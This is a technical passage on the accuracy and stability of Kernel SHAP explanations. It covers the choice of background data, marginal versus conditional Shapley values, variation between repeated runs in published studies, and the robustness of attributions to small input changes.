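The first two datasets have so few features that Kernel SHAP's default budget covers every coalition, so those errors come entirely from the background. Cutting the error by 40% with random sampling would take about 2.8 times as many rows, which agrees with the two- to threefold saving Baniecki and colleagues report over many more datasets. Selecting 128 rows from 20,000 took less than a second, while explaining 9,000 predictions with 128 background rows took half an hour.

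The method needs a sensible measure of the distance between rows, which is harder to define for categorical features. Baniecki and colleagues replaced each category with a number based on the average outcome for that category.

### Why k-means centres change the target

The shap library's documentation also suggests shortening a large background with k-means, which groups similar rows into clusters and replaces each cluster with its centre, the average of its rows. For a linear model, this doesn't change the attributions, because they depend on the background only through its average, and the centres, weighted by cluster size, have the same average as the original rows.

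For other models, the output at an average row generally differs from the average output over the rows. Suppose the background for the running example contains (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). The exact attributions are 17, 7 and 4 against the first row and 0, 0 and 12 against the second, so the target is their average, 8.5, 3.5 and 8. A single cluster has its centre at (0.5, 0.5, 0), which gives attributions of 9.75, 4.75 and 7. These sum to 21.5 instead of 20 because the model outputs 6.5 at the centre but 8 on average over the two rows.

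Sampling more coalitions would not bring these attributions to the target, because they are the exact Shapley values for a different background. The difference shrinks with more clusters, since each centre then lies closer to the rows it replaces. The library's function also rounds each coordinate of a centre to a value that occurs in the data. This keeps categories valid, but the combination of values may still match no real row. Baniecki and colleagues tested k-medoids, a form of clustering that selects real rows, and found it gave less accurate explanations than kernel thinning. K-means and compressed backgrounds also differ in how much they change between runs, which the next section covers.

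An analyst may change the background data on purpose. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) describes the background as prior information about the population and proposes balancing it when one outcome is rare. The attributions then compare a patient with a population in which that outcome is more common than in reality, so readers need to know about the change. More generally, a selectively chosen background can mislead readers.

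### Marginal and conditional values for correlated features

The marginal rule ignores the known features when it fills in the absent ones, and the conditional rule takes them into account. The difference is easiest to see in an example that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use. In credit terms, suppose a model outputs 1 for applicants with a high income (feature 1) and 0 for the others, and ignores whether they pay high taxes (feature 2). Half the applicants in the data have both a high income and high taxes, and the other half have neither. For an applicant with both, the coalition values are:

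| Coalition | none | {1} | {2} | {1,2} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The marginal and conditional rules differ only for coalition {2}. Under the conditional rule, high taxes imply a high income, so the expected output is 1. The marginal attributions are 0.5 for income and 0 for taxes, while the conditional attributions are 0.25 for each.

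Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal rule is right because the explanation should measure how the inputs affect the model's output. They distinguish an applicant's real features from the numbers entered into the model. In the real world, income affects taxes, but someone can change the income field without changing the tax field. The effect of setting some inputs by hand is exactly the marginal average, which can be computed without knowing how the features influence each other. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's software computes the right quantity, although they describe it in their theory as an approximation of the conditional average, and researchers who replace it with a better estimate of that average make the result worse.

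Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) argue instead, in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, that $v(S)$ should be the best prediction of the model's output given only the features in $S$. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average output conditional on those features. They warn that Kernel SHAP, which treats features as independent, can give completely wrong answers when the features are highly dependent.

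The marginal rule also creates inputs that cannot exist, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years of work experience, and the model's output for them may be arbitrary. *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (2024) estimated how often this happens by training a classifier to distinguish real rows from artificial ones. At the paper's chosen threshold, 54% of the inputs the marginal rule created for a bike rental dataset and 45% of those for a census dataset were unlike the real data. Filling in absent features from a single reference row raised these figures to 67% and 76%.

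Neither side's experiments could settle the dispute, because each side took its own kind of Shapley value as the correct answer. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and took the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean as the correct attribution. This is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so the marginal rule was certain to do better. Aas and colleagues took the conditional Shapley values as correct. With three normally distributed features and a linear model, they found that ordinary Kernel SHAP did worse than every conditional method once the correlation exceeded 0.05.

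Sundararajan and Najmi object to the conditional rule on grounds of fairness. It may give a large attribution to a feature that an auditor has prohibited, even when the model doesn't use that feature. They trained a linear model that used only three of the ten features in the records of 442 diabetes patients, and the conditional rule assigned nonzero attributions to the other seven.

But the marginal rule also has a drawback, because it can give different attributions to models that make the same predictions. A second credit model that used taxes and ignored income would match the first model's prediction for every applicant in the data. Its marginal attributions would be 0 for income and 0.5 for taxes, the reverse of the first model's, while its conditional attributions would still be 0.25 each. Someone studying how income and taxes relate to creditworthiness would probably prefer the conditional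 attributions, since it was an accident of training which of the two interchangeable features the model used, while an auditor who needs to know which fields the model uses would prefer the marginal ones.

Sarpong and Commey call the question of which attribution is correct "usually ill-posed", and that seems right here because the two rules are answers to different questions. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes another rule that uses known causal relationships between the features, so that changing income would also change taxes but not the reverse.

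### Conditional values need an estimated distribution

The marginal rule needs only rows of data, while the conditional rule needs the distribution of the absent features given the known ones, separately for every coalition. Nobody knows these distributions for real data, so the software has to estimate them. Sampling more coalitions or drawing more samples from the estimated distributions does not remove the resulting error.

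The simplest estimate averages the model's output over the rows that match the known features exactly. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if none of the input's feature values occurs in any other row, as is common with continuous measurements, the only matching row is the input itself. Every nonempty coalition then has the same value, the prediction, so all features receive equal attributions regardless of the model. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to cause this. Counting near matches instead of exact ones avoids the problem, but the attributions then depend on how near a match has to be.

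Aas and colleagues weight each row by its closeness to the input on the known features. If the weights fall quickly with distance, only a few rows affect the estimate, so it is noisy. If they fall slowly, rows unlike the input also affect it, and in the limit the method returns marginal values. The weighting worked well with up to about three known features. With more, it did worse than assuming the data follow a normal distribution or a more flexible variant of one, so they recommend combining the two approaches.

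Other methods train a neural network to produce plausible values for the absent features. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Model for Accurate Estimation of Shapley Values in Feature Attribution*, use one network for all coalitions because estimating a separate distribution for each coalition quickly becomes infeasible. They point out that an earlier method of this type, based on a variational autoencoder, adds its own error because a single network has to approximate so many distributions.

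### Over-informative and under-informative explanations

*Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* takes the conditional Shapley values as the target and splits the error of any attempt to estimate them into two parts. If $\hat\phi$ is the estimate from the available data and $\hat\phi_\infty$ is what the same method would return with unlimited data, then

$$\hat\phi - \phi = \underbrace{(\hat\phi - \hat\phi_\infty)}_{\text{observation bias}} + \underbrace{(\hat\phi_\infty - \phi)}_{\text{structural bias}}$$

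Observation bias comes from having too few rows, and structural bias comes from wrong assumptions, such as independence between features. They correspond to overfitting and underfitting in an ordinary prediction model, and reducing one often increases the other.

An explanation with a large observation bias is over-informative, meaning that it attributes information to features that have none. For example, suppose the model ignores feature 2, which is independent of feature 1, and no other row in the data has the input's value of feature 2. Exact matching then estimates the value of coalition {2} from the input's row alone. If this estimate is 10 too high, feature 2 receives an attribution of 5 instead of 0.

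An explanation with a large structural bias is under-informative, because it misses information that features share. In the bike rental data, two features have a correlation of 0.99. The marginal rule and the other methods that assume a fixed distribution for the absent features gave one of the two a much larger attribution than the other. A neural network trained to estimate the conditional averages gave them similar attributions. In the census data, two features hold the same information on different scales. The marginal rule assigned importance to only one of them, while the network assigned it to both, though not equally.

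The network had the opposite weakness. Even after training on the full dataset, it gave a high attribution to an added pure noise feature when that feature took unusual values, which happened in about one in a thousand rows. The marginal estimates also stabilized with far fewer rows.

If the target is the marginal values instead, assuming independence adds no error. The only remaining error is the variation from using a limited number of background rows.

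### Unusual inputs have less precise explanations

Average error rates for conditional methods hide large differences between individual explanations. The reason is visible in a model that outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, where both features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. Knowing $x_2$ changes the expected output to $\rho x_2$, so the conditional Shapley value of feature 2 is

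$$\phi_2 = \frac{\rho\, x_2}{2}$$

If the true correlation is 0.5, an estimate of it from 100 rows has a standard error of about 0.075. That gives $\phi_2$ a standard error of 0.02 for an input with $x_2 = 0.5$, and about six times as much, 0.11, for an unusual input with $x_2 = 3$.

Olsen (2023), in *Precision of Individual Shapley Value Explanations*, found that every method had its largest errors on the inputs farthest from the centre of the training data. He used simulated data, so he could compute the true conditional values. The simulations had eight correlated features, 1,000 training rows and 250 predictions to explain. Methods that correctly assumed a normal distribution were more accurate overall, but they also did worse on these distant inputs.

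Part of this pattern arises because Olsen measured absolute errors, and predictions far from the average have larger attributions. The errors can be larger for predictions close to the average when measured relative to the size of the attributions. Most methods still identified the important features in the three explanations he plotted in full. He therefore considers a rough ranking fairly safe even for unusual inputs, but advises more caution if the attribution values are used in further analysis.

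## How much Kernel SHAP explanations change between runs

Kernel SHAP can explain the same prediction differently from one run to the next because it draws different coalitions, different background rows, or both. Two studies have measured these changes in detail. Kelodjou and colleagues repeated explanations with small sampling budgets and traced the differences to the coalitions. Hwang and colleagues redrew the background rows, mostly for models with so few features that Kernel SHAP could evaluate every coalition.

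### Three ways to compare two explanations

The simplest measure is the Euclidean distance between the two lists of attributions, $\|\phi - \phi'\|_2$. The top-$k$ Jaccard distance compares only the sets of $k$ features with the largest absolute attributions. It is the number of features in exactly one of the two sets divided by the number in at least one. With $k = 3$, it is 0 if the sets contain the same features, 0.5 if one feature differs, 0.8 if two differ and 1 if all three do.

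Rank-biased overlap also takes the order into account. If $A_\ell$ is the share of the top $\ell$ features that the two rankings have in common, then

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d} p^{\ell-1}A_\ell + p^d$$

Hwang and colleagues set the parameter $p$ of rank-biased overlap (RBO) to $1 - 1/d$ and report 1 − RBO, which is 0 for identical rankings. Disagreement about the first few features counts most because those features affect nearly every term of the sum that defines RBO.

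These measures can disagree about which explanations are most alike. Suppose three runs explain the same prediction as follows:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Run B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Run C | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Runs A and B are 0.04 apart in Euclidean distance, but they have different leading features, a top-3 Jaccard distance of 0.5 and a 1 − RBO of 0.40. Runs A and C are 0.10 apart, but both rank measures are 0 because the features are in the same order. Someone who reads only the list of main reasons would see no difference between A and C, but a further calculation using the attributions would differ more between those runs than between A and B.

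### Repeated runs with small budgets

Kelodjou and colleagues picked ten test inputs at random from each of eight datasets and explained each input 20 times with the shap library. The models were support vector machines, random forests, logistic regressions and multilayer perceptrons (simple neural networks). Each explanation kept only four features, and the measure of stability was

$$J = \frac{|S_1 \cap S_2 \cap \dots \cap S_{20}|}{|S_1 \cup S_2 \cup \dots \cup S_{20}|}$$

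where $S_r$ is the set of features with nonzero attributions in run $r$. This version of Jaccard measures similarity, so 1 means that all 20 runs selected the same four features. Changes in the order or size of the attributions do not affect it.

The paper's opening example is one input from the Dry Bean dataset, which has 16 features. With a budget of 200, the 20 explanations of this input scored 0.74. The formula can't give that score for four-feature lists. It gives 1 if all the lists match. Otherwise, at most three features are common to all the lists and at least five appear in total, so the score is at most 0.6. The 0.74 is probably an average over pairs of runs. If so, between 26% and 65% of the pairs listed different features, because a pair with different lists scores between 0 and 0.6.

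At this budget, the library evaluates all 32 coalitions in layer 1 and draws the other 168 from the 65,502 in the higher layers. Kelodjou and colleagues concluded that these random draws are the main source of instability, and they designed a variant called ST-SHAP to limit them. ST-SHAP fills the layers in order for as long as the budget allows, then samples only from the first layer it can't complete. In the earlier example with 15 features and a budget of 1,200, this leaves out layers 5 to 7.

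If the budget exactly completes a layer, nothing is left to chance. The table shows the budgets at which this happens, next to the shap library's default:

| | Features | Layer 1 | Layers 1–2 | Layers 1–3 | Default budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 12 | 24 | 156 | 596 | 2,072 |
| Boston | 13 | 26 | 182 | 754 | 2,074 |
| Dry Bean | 16 | 32 | 272 | 1,392 | 2,080 |
| Movie | 19 | 38 | 380 | 2,318 | 2,086 |
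| Credit Card, HELOC | 23 | 46 | 552 | 4,094 | 2,094 |
| Breast cancer (WDBC) | 30 | 60 | 930 | 9,050 | 2,108 |
| Spambase | 57 | 114 | 3,306 | 61,826 | 2,162 |

ST-SHAP necessarily scored 1.0 at every complete-layer budget. It was also more stable than Kernel SHAP close to those budgets, and on Dry Bean it was generally more stable at the budgets in between as well. Kelodjou and colleagues repeated part of the test with the Variable Stability Index, a measure designed for LIME, and got curves with nearly the same shape.

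The tests mostly used budgets much smaller than the library's default. Apart from the complete-layer budgets, Kelodjou and colleagues tried the same 14 budgets, from 10 to 2,000 samples, on every dataset, and added 3,500 for Spambase. Eleven of the 14 are 200 or less, under a tenth of the default, and some are too small even for layer 1. We can therefore infer little from the low scores at these budgets about explanations made with the default setting. The scores are more relevant to users of Captum, whose default is 25 samples, or to anyone who has lowered the budget because the model is slow.

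Keeping only four features also lowers the scores, because a feature near the cutoff can drop off the list even if its attribution hardly changes.

### Stable layers compared with exact values

Perfect stability does not make ST-SHAP accurate, as the first section's results for Boston and Dry Bean showed. Kelodjou and colleagues compared layer-1 attributions with exact Shapley values on five datasets in all, this time keeping all the features. The table gives the mean $R^2$, with the median in brackets:

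| | Support vector machine | Random forest | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.98 (0.99) | 0.99 (0.99) | 0.99 (0.99) |
| Movie | 1.0 (1.0) | 0.99 (0.99) | 0.95 (0.95) |
| Credit Card | 0.94 (0.98) | 0.02 (0.21) | 0.81 (0.83) |
| Adult | 1.0 (1.0) | 0.65 (0.77) | 0.41 (0.69) |
| Dry Bean | −0.07 (0.51) | 0.74 (0.79) | 0.75 (0.80) |

The mean is at least 0.94 for eight of the 15 models. For the random forest on Credit Card, it is 0.02, which is hardly better than giving every feature the same attribution. This mean comes from only ten inputs, but the median is also poor. The rankings are better than the attributions, with a mean Kendall correlation of 0.64, so about 18% of feature pairs are in the wrong order. Layer 1 leaves out what a feature adds in the middle of an ordering, so the forest's predictions probably depend on interactions that appear only there.

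Kelodjou and colleagues also checked how well the fitted linear function reproduces the model's outputs, and concluded that ST-SHAP does not reduce the quality of explanations. This check is weak because it uses the coalitions the regression was fitted to. On Credit Card, both methods scored between 0.97 and 1.0, although the layer-1 attributions for one of the models were nearly useless. On Dry Bean, the fit tended to get worse as the budget grew, because coalitions from higher layers are harder for a linear function to match. An analyst who used this measure to choose the budget would often set it too low.

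ST-SHAP compares more favourably with Kernel SHAP at other budgets when both are checked against exact values. On most of the datasets, the two methods were about equally accurate overall, and at small budgets Kernel SHAP was sometimes worse, especially for support vector machines. So filling the layers in order is a reasonable way to use a small budget. However, Kernel SHAP ranked the features better for the multilayer perceptron on Dry Bean and slightly better on Movie.

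Some users can get both stability and accuracy by computing exact Shapley values. For the models with 12 or 13 features, this took only 1.5 to 2.8 times as long as Kernel SHAP with 2,000 coalitions. An exact explanation of the Adult random forest took 0.099 seconds, compared with 0.067 for Kernel SHAP. With 19 features, exact values took 55 to 82 times as long.

### Repeated runs with new background rows

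Hwang and colleagues trained decision trees, random forests, boosted trees, multilayer perceptrons and FT-Transformers (neural networks that adapt the transformer architecture to tables) on four tabular datasets. They explained every test input five times, each time with a new background of 100 training rows, and compared all ten pairs of runs. The budget was $2^d$ coalitions, capped at 1,024.

The results for the FT-Transformer with randomly drawn backgrounds were:

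| | German Credit | Diabetes | ACS Income | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 16 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Test inputs | 198 | 79 | 9,192 | 9,000 |
| Pairs of runs with a different top three | 28% | 30% | 24% | 49% |
| Pairs of runs with a different leading feature | 4.4% | 5.9% | – | 42.9% |
| Inputs whose leading feature changed in any of the five runs | 8.1% | 11.4% | – | 67.7% |

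On German Credit and Diabetes, most of the changes happened near the bottom of the top three. The feature with the largest average attribution over the five runs ranked first in about 96–97% of runs on those two datasets, but in only 70.2% on Give Me Some Credit. The model was the same in every run, so a borrower who asked twice for the main reason behind her score would have had a good chance of getting two different answers.

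Longer lists of top features change more often between runs. For the FT-Transformer on German Credit, the share of pairs of runs with different lists rose from 14.3% for the top two features to 25.9% for the top three, 35.8% for the top four and 45.7% for the top five. These figures are averages over four ways of choosing background rows, including k-means, which varies very little, so a lender who must give four reasons and draws the rows at random would probably see the reasons differ in more than 36% of reruns.

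The most striking case is a German Credit applicant whom the FT-Transformer rated a bad risk with 94% probability. No two of the five runs gave the same top three features, and six features appeared in the top three at least once. One feature, the number of existing credits, ranked from second to eleventh, with attributions between 0.004 and 0.084. This applicant is far from typical. Her explanation has no features in what Hwang and colleagues call the stable core, meaning those that make the top three in at least four of the five runs, while the median German Credit applicant has three.

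Choosing rows by kernel thinning, the method of Baniecki and colleagues, reduced how often the leading feature differed on Give Me Some Credit, from 42.9% of pairs with random rows to 32.0%. On German Credit and Diabetes, the leading feature differed slightly more often than with random rows. The ranking also still changed with stratified sampling, which draws equal numbers of rows from five bands of predicted probability. Hwang and colleagues found similar patterns with permutation sampling.

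### Why Euclidean distance shows almost no change

The same explanations look stable when measured by Euclidean distance. Hwang and colleagues compared each measure with a reference level from a random model to give a sense of scale. With 100 or more background rows, at most 0.21% of pairs exceeded the reference level for Euclidean distance on any dataset.

That reference comes from a Dirichlet distribution, which randomly splits a fixed total of 0.4 among the features. On average, the top third of the features get about 60–80% of the total. The typical distance between two such splits varies with the settings, and the threshold is the lowest of these distances. For the 10 features of Give Me Some Credit, the formula gives a threshold of 0.125.

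The fixed total makes this threshold hard to reach when attributions are small. If the absolute attributions in each of two explanations sum to less than 0.06, the explanations can't be 0.125 apart, even if their rankings have nothing in common. Only 6.7% of the borrowers in Give Me Some Credit run into serious repayment trouble, so most predictions are probably low and many explanations probably have attributions that small. The background tests support this: with only 25 background rows, up to 32% of the FT-Transformer's explanation pairs exceeded the threshold on ACS Income, but none did on Give Me Some Credit, where the rankings were least stable. The near absence of large Euclidean distances on Give Me Some Credit is therefore weak evidence of stability.

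For rankings, the reference is a Mallows model, which scrambles a common ranking. Each possible ranking has a probability proportional to $q^s$, where $s$ is the number of feature pairs in the opposite order from the common ranking and $q$ controls the amount of scrambling. With only two features and $q = 0.3$, the ranking would be reversed 23% of the time. Hwang and colleagues used $q$ from 0.3 to 0.5 because 0.4 roughly matched the variation they observed. They also chose the Dirichlet settings to match observed attributions.

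A threshold tuned to the data can't show whether the variation is large in any absolute sense. Hwang and colleagues note that exceeding it is only a description and doesn't establish statistical significance or practical harm. This limitation hardly matters for the top-three results, because the threshold is below 0.5, the smallest possible nonzero distance, so the percentages in the table are how often the top three changed. It does matter for RBO, where between 23% and 42% of pairs exceeded the threshold for the decision tree and the two neural networks on Give Me Some Credit.

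### Separating background error from coalition error

The budget of 1,024 covers every coalition for models with up to 10 features, so coalition sampling did not contribute to the changes between runs on Diabetes, ACS Income and Give Me Some Credit. The new background rows must account for those changes. ST-SHAP would not have helped on these three datasets, since every layer was already complete. Only German Credit, with 16 features and 65,534 proper coalitions, had error from both coalition sampling and the choice of background rows.

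Hwang and colleagues could not fix the coalitions to separate the two on German Credit, because the Kernel SHAP explainer's seed parameter had no effect on coalition sampling in the version they used.

Their tests with larger backgrounds separate background-sampling error from coalition-sampling error. On Diabetes, when the background was the full training set of 313 rows, the changes fell to zero after rounding. On German Credit, with all 790 training rows in the background, only the sampled coalitions could change between runs, yet the top three features still differed in about 9–13% of pairs of runs for the neural networks. Those runs used about half the library's default of 2,080 coalition samples, so the default should give somewhat less variation.

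On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 random rows reduced the share of run pairs with different top-three features from 49% to 19% for the FT-Transformer. The error in the attributions should have fallen to about a quarter of its original size under the square-root rule for background rows. Rankings improve more slowly because nearly tied features keep swapping places. Some intermediate background sizes also did no better than smaller ones.

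In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) took 50 inputs from each of four datasets and explained each input 50 times. On Diabetes, the SHAP attributions were identical across runs to the precision of the output, whereas Hwang and colleagues had found a different top three in 30% of pairs on what appear to be the same records. The models differed, but the more important difference is almost certainly that Conti and colleagues kept the background fixed. With eight features and every coalition evaluated, a fixed background leaves Kernel SHAP with no randomness.

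Attributions were also constant on their customer churn data, but varied on their heart disease and mobile phone data. To measure the variation, Conti and colleagues estimated the distribution of each feature's attribution over the 50 runs and calculated how little two distributions $p$ and $q$ overlap:

$$d(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p,q)}{\int \max(p,q)}$$

A Jaccard distance can measure how little the distributions of two features' scores overlap across runs. A ranking is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number for which every pair among its top $k$ features has a distance of at least 0.9. If the errors in two features' scores are independent and normal with equal standard deviations, a distance of 0.9 means the average scores are about 2.7 standard deviations apart, and the features would swap order in about 3% of runs. With random forests, SHAP was at least as stable as LIME for 74%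 of the heart disease inputs and 96% of the mobile phone inputs. SHAP's least important features overlapped the most.

Explanations still vary between runs under the conditional rule for absent features. On Diabetes, Hwang and colleagues estimated conditional Shapley values by fitting decision trees to the training data and drawing 1,000 samples. The leading feature differed in 5.2% of pairs of runs for the FT-Transformer and 5.8% for the multilayer perceptron, compared with 7.1% and 9.0% for marginal values with 100 background rows. The marginal figures would fall with more background rows, so these results don't show that conditional values are inherently more stable.

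### K-means backgrounds are stable but often give different rankings

Of the four ways to choose background rows, k-means produced by far the smallest changes between runs, because repeated clustering finds nearly the same centres each time. But using the centres changes the values being estimated, as the section on background data explained. Hwang and colleagues measured how much the resulting explanations differ from those that use the full training set.

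On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the mean Euclidean distance from the full-background explanation was 0.026 to 0.051 with a k-means background, depending on the model. With a background of random rows, it was 0.006 to 0.010. The top three features with k-means differed from the full-background top three in 78% to 90% of comparisons. For the decision tree, the top three differed in 89% of comparisons with k-means, 16% with kernel thinning and 6% with random rows.

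The decision tree gives the cleanest comparison with the full-background explanations. For some neural networks, those explanations came from a separate run whose attributions implied a different prediction for the same input, with a difference of as much as 0.22 for the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit. Part of the measured distance for these networks may therefore not come from the background. This does not affect the comparisons between repeated runs, because the model's output matched across those runs to numerical precision.

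An analyst who chose a background method only by how little its explanations changed between runs would pick k-means. On this decision tree, the analyst would then usually report the wrong top three features, if the goal was to match the explanations computed with the full training set. Conti and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't detect this kind of error either. The measure can also mislead when two features are exactly tied, because it treats a narrow distribution and a wide one with the same average as well separated.

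### Confident predictions

Unstable explanations are not limited to borderline predictions. Hwang and colleagues compared predictions with a probability below 0.1 or above 0.9, which they called certain, with those between 0.4 and 0.6. The uncertain predictions generally had less stable explanations, but the top three features also changed for many certain predictions. For several kinds of model on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, rankings varied at least as much for certain predictions as for uncertain ones.

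Their explanation is that the attributions for these predictions are small and close together, so modest errors can reorder them. The definition of "certain" probably contributes. Suppose the average prediction on Give Me Some Credit is close to the 6.7% of borrowers who run into financial trouble. A borrower with a predicted risk of 5% then counts as certain, but the sum of her attributions is less than 0.02 in absolute value. Little distinguishes her from the average borrower, so the explanation has little to rank.

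### Retrained models

Hwang and colleagues also trained each model with five different seeds and explained the same inputs each time, keeping the explainer's settings fixed. On German Credit and Diabetes, retraining generally changed the explanations more than redrawing the background did, although this depended on the model. On ACS Income and Give Me Some Credit, redrawing the background changed them more.

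They suggest that models vary more when there is little training data, which seems likely with 313 or 790 training rows. The background also varies less on these datasets, because 100 rows are a larger share of the total. Drawing 100 of 313 rows gives a standard error about 18% lower than drawing 100 from a very large dataset, by the earlier formula for sampling without repeats.

Some of the change after retraining may be correct, because a retrained model has its own exact Shapley values. The comparison still helps in deciding where to use computing time. On Diabetes, 313 background rows already remove all the sampling error, so any remaining change must come from retraining.

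### Inputs with hundreds of features

Most real applications of Kernel SHAP to text, images or medical records involve far more features than these tests. Hwang and colleagues tested it on heart recordings from 84 patients, described by 278 features, with 1,024 coalitions and the library's default of keeping ten features. The top feature differed in 34% to 38% of pairs of runs, depending on the model and how they chose the background rows, and the top three differed in 78% to 84%. Two runs for the same patient typically shared only about five of their ten features.

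Background rows, coalitions and feature selection all varied in this test. Coalition sampling probably caused more error than on the smaller datasets, because even layer 1 has 556 coalitions here. By the weight test described earlier, the library would not enumerate any layer, and only about 166 of the 1,024 random draws would fall in layer 1. Feature selection also had a visible effect: in 64% to 78% of the pairs with different top threes, at least one feature in the top three of one run had an attribution of exactly zero in the other.

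Text has the same problem, since each word or word fragment (token) is a feature. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (2023) explained the predictions of classifiers that judge whether Yelp reviews are positive and classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, repeating each explanation with five random seeds. The paper compared the token rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. It found low correlations between runs under common settings, especially for long texts.

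Review length matters under the library's default budget. For a review of 250 tokens, that budget would be 2,548 samples, while layer 1 has 500 coalitions and layer 2 has 62,250. Random draws would reach layer 1 about 420 times, too few to cover its 500 coalitions, so the library would again sample every layer at random.

Short texts avoid this difficulty but still require a choice of replacements for absent words. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) examines the five-word film review "plot is fun but confusing", which a BERT language model classified as negative. With randomly chosen replacements, "confusing" and "fun" were the most influential words regardless of the number of samples, but the ranks of "plot" and "but" were misleading in most cases. Five words make only 32 coalitions, so the cause is probably the unnatural sentences that random replacement creates rather than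 too few samples, and more sampling would not fix it.

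## How explanations respond to small changes in the input or the model

When an analyst reruns an explanation with the same model, input and background data, the exact Shapley values stay the same, so any change in the estimates comes from estimation error. If the input or the model changes slightly, the exact values usually change too. Robustness tests therefore measure a mixture of the model's behavior and estimation error.

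### The local Lipschitz measure

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the measure that most later work builds on. It searches the inputs within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the original for the one where the explanation changes most relative to the distance moved:

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2}$$

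A value of 3 means that the attributions change by up to three times as much as the input does. No particular value is ideal, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used the measure only to compare methods. For categorical data, where tiny changes are meaningless, they compared each input only with nearby rows of the test set.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained random forests on standard tabular datasets and used an optimizer to search near each input for the point that showed the most instability in its explanation. They limited the search to 40 explanations per input because LIME and SHAP were slow. On the Boston housing data, the optimizer found pairs of almost identical houses with considerably different explanations. In a two-dimensional example, both methods were stable for a linear model but varied a lot between neighbouring inputs for a neural network. They concluded that most explanation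 methods are not robust, and that methods such as LIME and SHAP, which only query the model, are less robust than those that use its gradients.

Later results depend on the model, the measure and the kind of change. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared SHAP with LIME and a method called LPI on logistic regression and naive Bayes models. SHAP was the most robust by the local Lipschitz measure, but LPI was the most robust when the comparison covered only the top five features. Conti and colleagues describe a study by Pawlicki in which shuffling feature values affected SHAP attributions more than adding Gaussian noise or inserting medians did.

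### How estimation error inflates the ratio

Suppose the attributions from two runs on the same input typically differ by 0.02. If the analyst moves the input by 0.01 between the runs, the measured ratio of attribution change to input change is about 2, even if the exact attributions haven't changed. With a step of 0.001, the ratio is about 20.

More generally, let $V(x)$ be the variance of the estimated attributions at $x$, summed over the features. If the two runs are independent and unbiased, and the inputs are a distance $h$ apart, the average squared ratio is

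$$\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|^2}{h^2} + \frac{V(x)+V(x')}{h^2}$$

If the exact attributions vary smoothly, the first term settles down as $h$ shrinks. The second grows without limit.

The earlier model $f(x) = 10x_1 + 6x_1x_2 + 12x_1x_2x_3$ shows how large the effect can be. For an input of all ones and a background row of zeros, lowering feature 3 by 0.01 lowers each exact attribution by 0.04, a ratio of 6.9. The table gives the typical ratio that an analyst would measure with ordinary Kernel SHAP, using new random coalitions for each explanation:

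| Change in feature 3 | Exact ratio | 100 coalitions | 10,000 coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 29 | 7.5 |
| 0.01 | 6.9 | 290 | 30 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 2,900 | 290 |

Searching for the maximum increases the effect of sampling error. Each of the 40 explanations is another chance for a large error, and the optimizer tends to pick inputs very close to the original, where errors have the largest effect. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did not report how much the explanations varied when the input stayed the same, so some of the fragility they found in SHAP is probably sampling error. However, 40 explanations may have been too few to find the worst case, which would make their figures too low.

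### Separating the two effects

The cleanest way to compare the two explanations is to compute exact Shapley values for both inputs with the same background rows. If the model has too many features for that, the analyst can use the same coalitions and background rows for both explanations. With feature selection off and the sample fixed, the Kernel SHAP estimate is a linear function of the coalition values. The change in the estimate therefore depends only on how much those values changed, and most of the error cancels.

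Reusing the same coalitions for both explanations works even with a poor sample. In the running example, the coalitions {1}, {2,3}, {1,2} and {3} gave the inaccurate attributions (19, 3, 6). If feature 3 falls by 0.01 and the analyst reuses these four coalitions, the attributions change by (−0.06, 0, −0.06). The ratio of the size of this change to the size of the input change is 8.5, close to the exact value of 6.9. If the second explanation uses {1}, {2,3}, {2} and {1,3} instead, the ratio is about 840. Sharing coalitions doesn't make the attributions accurate, and the ratio still depends somewhat on the sample, so it's worth repeating the comparison with several shared samples.

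An analyst who can't control the sampling can average explanations over several runs. With 100 runs per input, the typical difference of 0.02 falls to 0.002, and the false ratio at a step of 0.01 falls from 2 to 0.2. The analyst can also measure the average squared distance between reruns on the original input and subtract it from the average squared distance between the two inputs' explanations. This assumes the error is about the same size at both inputs, which is reasonable for a small step.

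### Tree models change in jumps

The ratio of the change in attributions to the change in input can be very large, even when the attributions are exact, if the model is a decision tree or a random forest, the kind of model Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used for most of their tabular tests. A tree's output stays constant until a feature crosses a split point and then jumps, and so do the attributions. If they jump by 0.05 when the input moves by 0.0001, the ratio is 500, although few users would care about a change of 0.05.

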